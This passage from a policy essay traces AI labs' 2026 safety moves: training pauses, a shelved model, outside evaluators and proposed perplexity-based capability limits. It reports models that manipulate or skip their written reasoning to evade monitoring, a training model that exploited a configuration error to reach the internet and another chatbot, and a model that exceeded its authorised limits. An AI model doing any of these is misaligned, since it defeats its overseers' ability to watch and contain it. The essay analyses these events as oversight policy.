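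His main technical worry was that companies were losing one of their best ways to check a model, which is to read the reasoning it writes as it works. Some models can now manipulate that text or solve complicated tasks without it. He expected progress to depend more and more on whether developers could still trust their monitoring.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, pointed out a circular argument in the essay. Pachocki wrote that the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly was "the need to build defensive systems". This is a serious problem for the plan to race now and slow down later, which assumes that the reasons for speed will weaken as AI becomes dangerous. Pachocki's reason gets stronger, because more dangerous AI calls for better defences. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), he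 had already told reporters in August that OpenAI felt an urgent need to prepare for similar development elsewhere, and a company that believes this will always find it hard to stop for long.

OpenAI's other actions also seemed at odds with the essay. On the same day, it reported that its researchers were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of their own. Pachocki was asking governments to require outside audits, but Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused the company of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for similar requirements in several states, including Massachusetts.

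Six days after Pachocki's essay, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that companies coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators regardless of what others did. According to the news agency ANI, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. He wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", as quoted in Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*.

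This is a clear case of one company's safety promise quickly leading to another. But evaluators can only report what they find. The part of Amodei's plan that would directly change the pace needed several companies to agree, and Altman's reply did not secure that agreement.

### The second pause and the shelved model

On 20 September an OpenAI model in training exploited a configuration error to access the internet, where it reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI contained the incident and stopped training its most capable models. It resumed training them 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

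During the pause, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research systems. They found flaws in almost every service that still had some outside connection, as Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported. OpenAI repaired the flaws, cut off live internet access in training, and gave its agents an "offline world" of saved web pages to practise on instead, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The restriction has no end date. It may matter more for safety than the 11-day pause did, though it is probably less of a burden on OpenAI, since the company says training does not need the live internet.

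While training was stopped, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model so far, largely because it kept to such limits. The shelving is a good sign for the company's testing, but it also gives reason to doubt that each new model will behave as well as the one before.

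### The proposal for shared limits

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its new safety reviews slowed its releases. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how much more capable than people AI may become. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose control of the future, and they asked every leading laboratory to say the same.

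They suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, an idea Pachocki had put forward on 22 November. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, the score that Kaplan and colleagues studied:

perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 6 is, on average, as unsure about the next token as if it were choosing among six equally likely ones. Under the scaling laws, ten times the compute would cut the loss from 2 to about 1.78 and the perplexity from 7.4 to 5.9.

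Perplexity is useful because it is hard to improve without training a better model, but a limit based on it could miss large gains in dangerous abilities. The reasoning training behind most recent progress rewards right answers rather than better predictions of text, so a model could become much more capable while its perplexity hardly changed. Altman and Brockman wanted to use perplexity alongside other tests. They also wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, a concern closer to what went wrong in 2026.

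Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories kept to it, or what would happen to one that did not. The proposal therefore has the same weakness as the stop-and-assist clause, which also left the difficult decisions for later. But a rule that applies to every company would not require OpenAI to declare that a competitor had won.

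### How much the pauses slowed anyone

The two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. At the recent rate of improvement on Epoch's index, a 25-day stop by the whole industry would have reduced progress by only about one point, far less than the uncertainty in a single score. Most laboratories kept working, so the actual effect was probably smaller. It is therefore impossible to tell from the public figures whether the pauses slowed the field.

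OpenAI lost more. It wrote in August that stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in November that the September pause had a "real competitive cost", though it gave no figures. It also complained of making these decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

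By the end of November, Anthropic had also slowed down, delaying the start of its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, Republic World reported. That was longer than OpenAI's two training pauses combined. Anthropic had its own security failures to correct, so it might have done this regardless of OpenAI. Still, within about four months, two of the strongest competitors had each delayed development by several weeks, which neither had done when the 2023 letter called for a pause. Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers had no obligation to do the same.

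OpenAI's pauses were partly what it had promised and partly a reaction to accidents. It delayed Astra under a rule it had published before the model existed, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, before the model was known to have harmed any outsider. The September pause followed a breakout that OpenAI's safeguards had failed to prevent. The August training pause had both kinds of cause, but OpenAI learned how weak its defences were only from the attack on Hugging Face.

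A pause of 25 days is very short by the standard of the argument for racing first, since Alexander's example had a laboratory giving up a two-year lead. But if a leading model now stays in front for about seven weeks, 25 days is roughly half the lead OpenAI could expect to have. OpenAI resumed training after both pauses once it had fixed the particular faults it had found, although Pachocki had written between them that nobody had yet solved the underlying problem of keeping such models under control.
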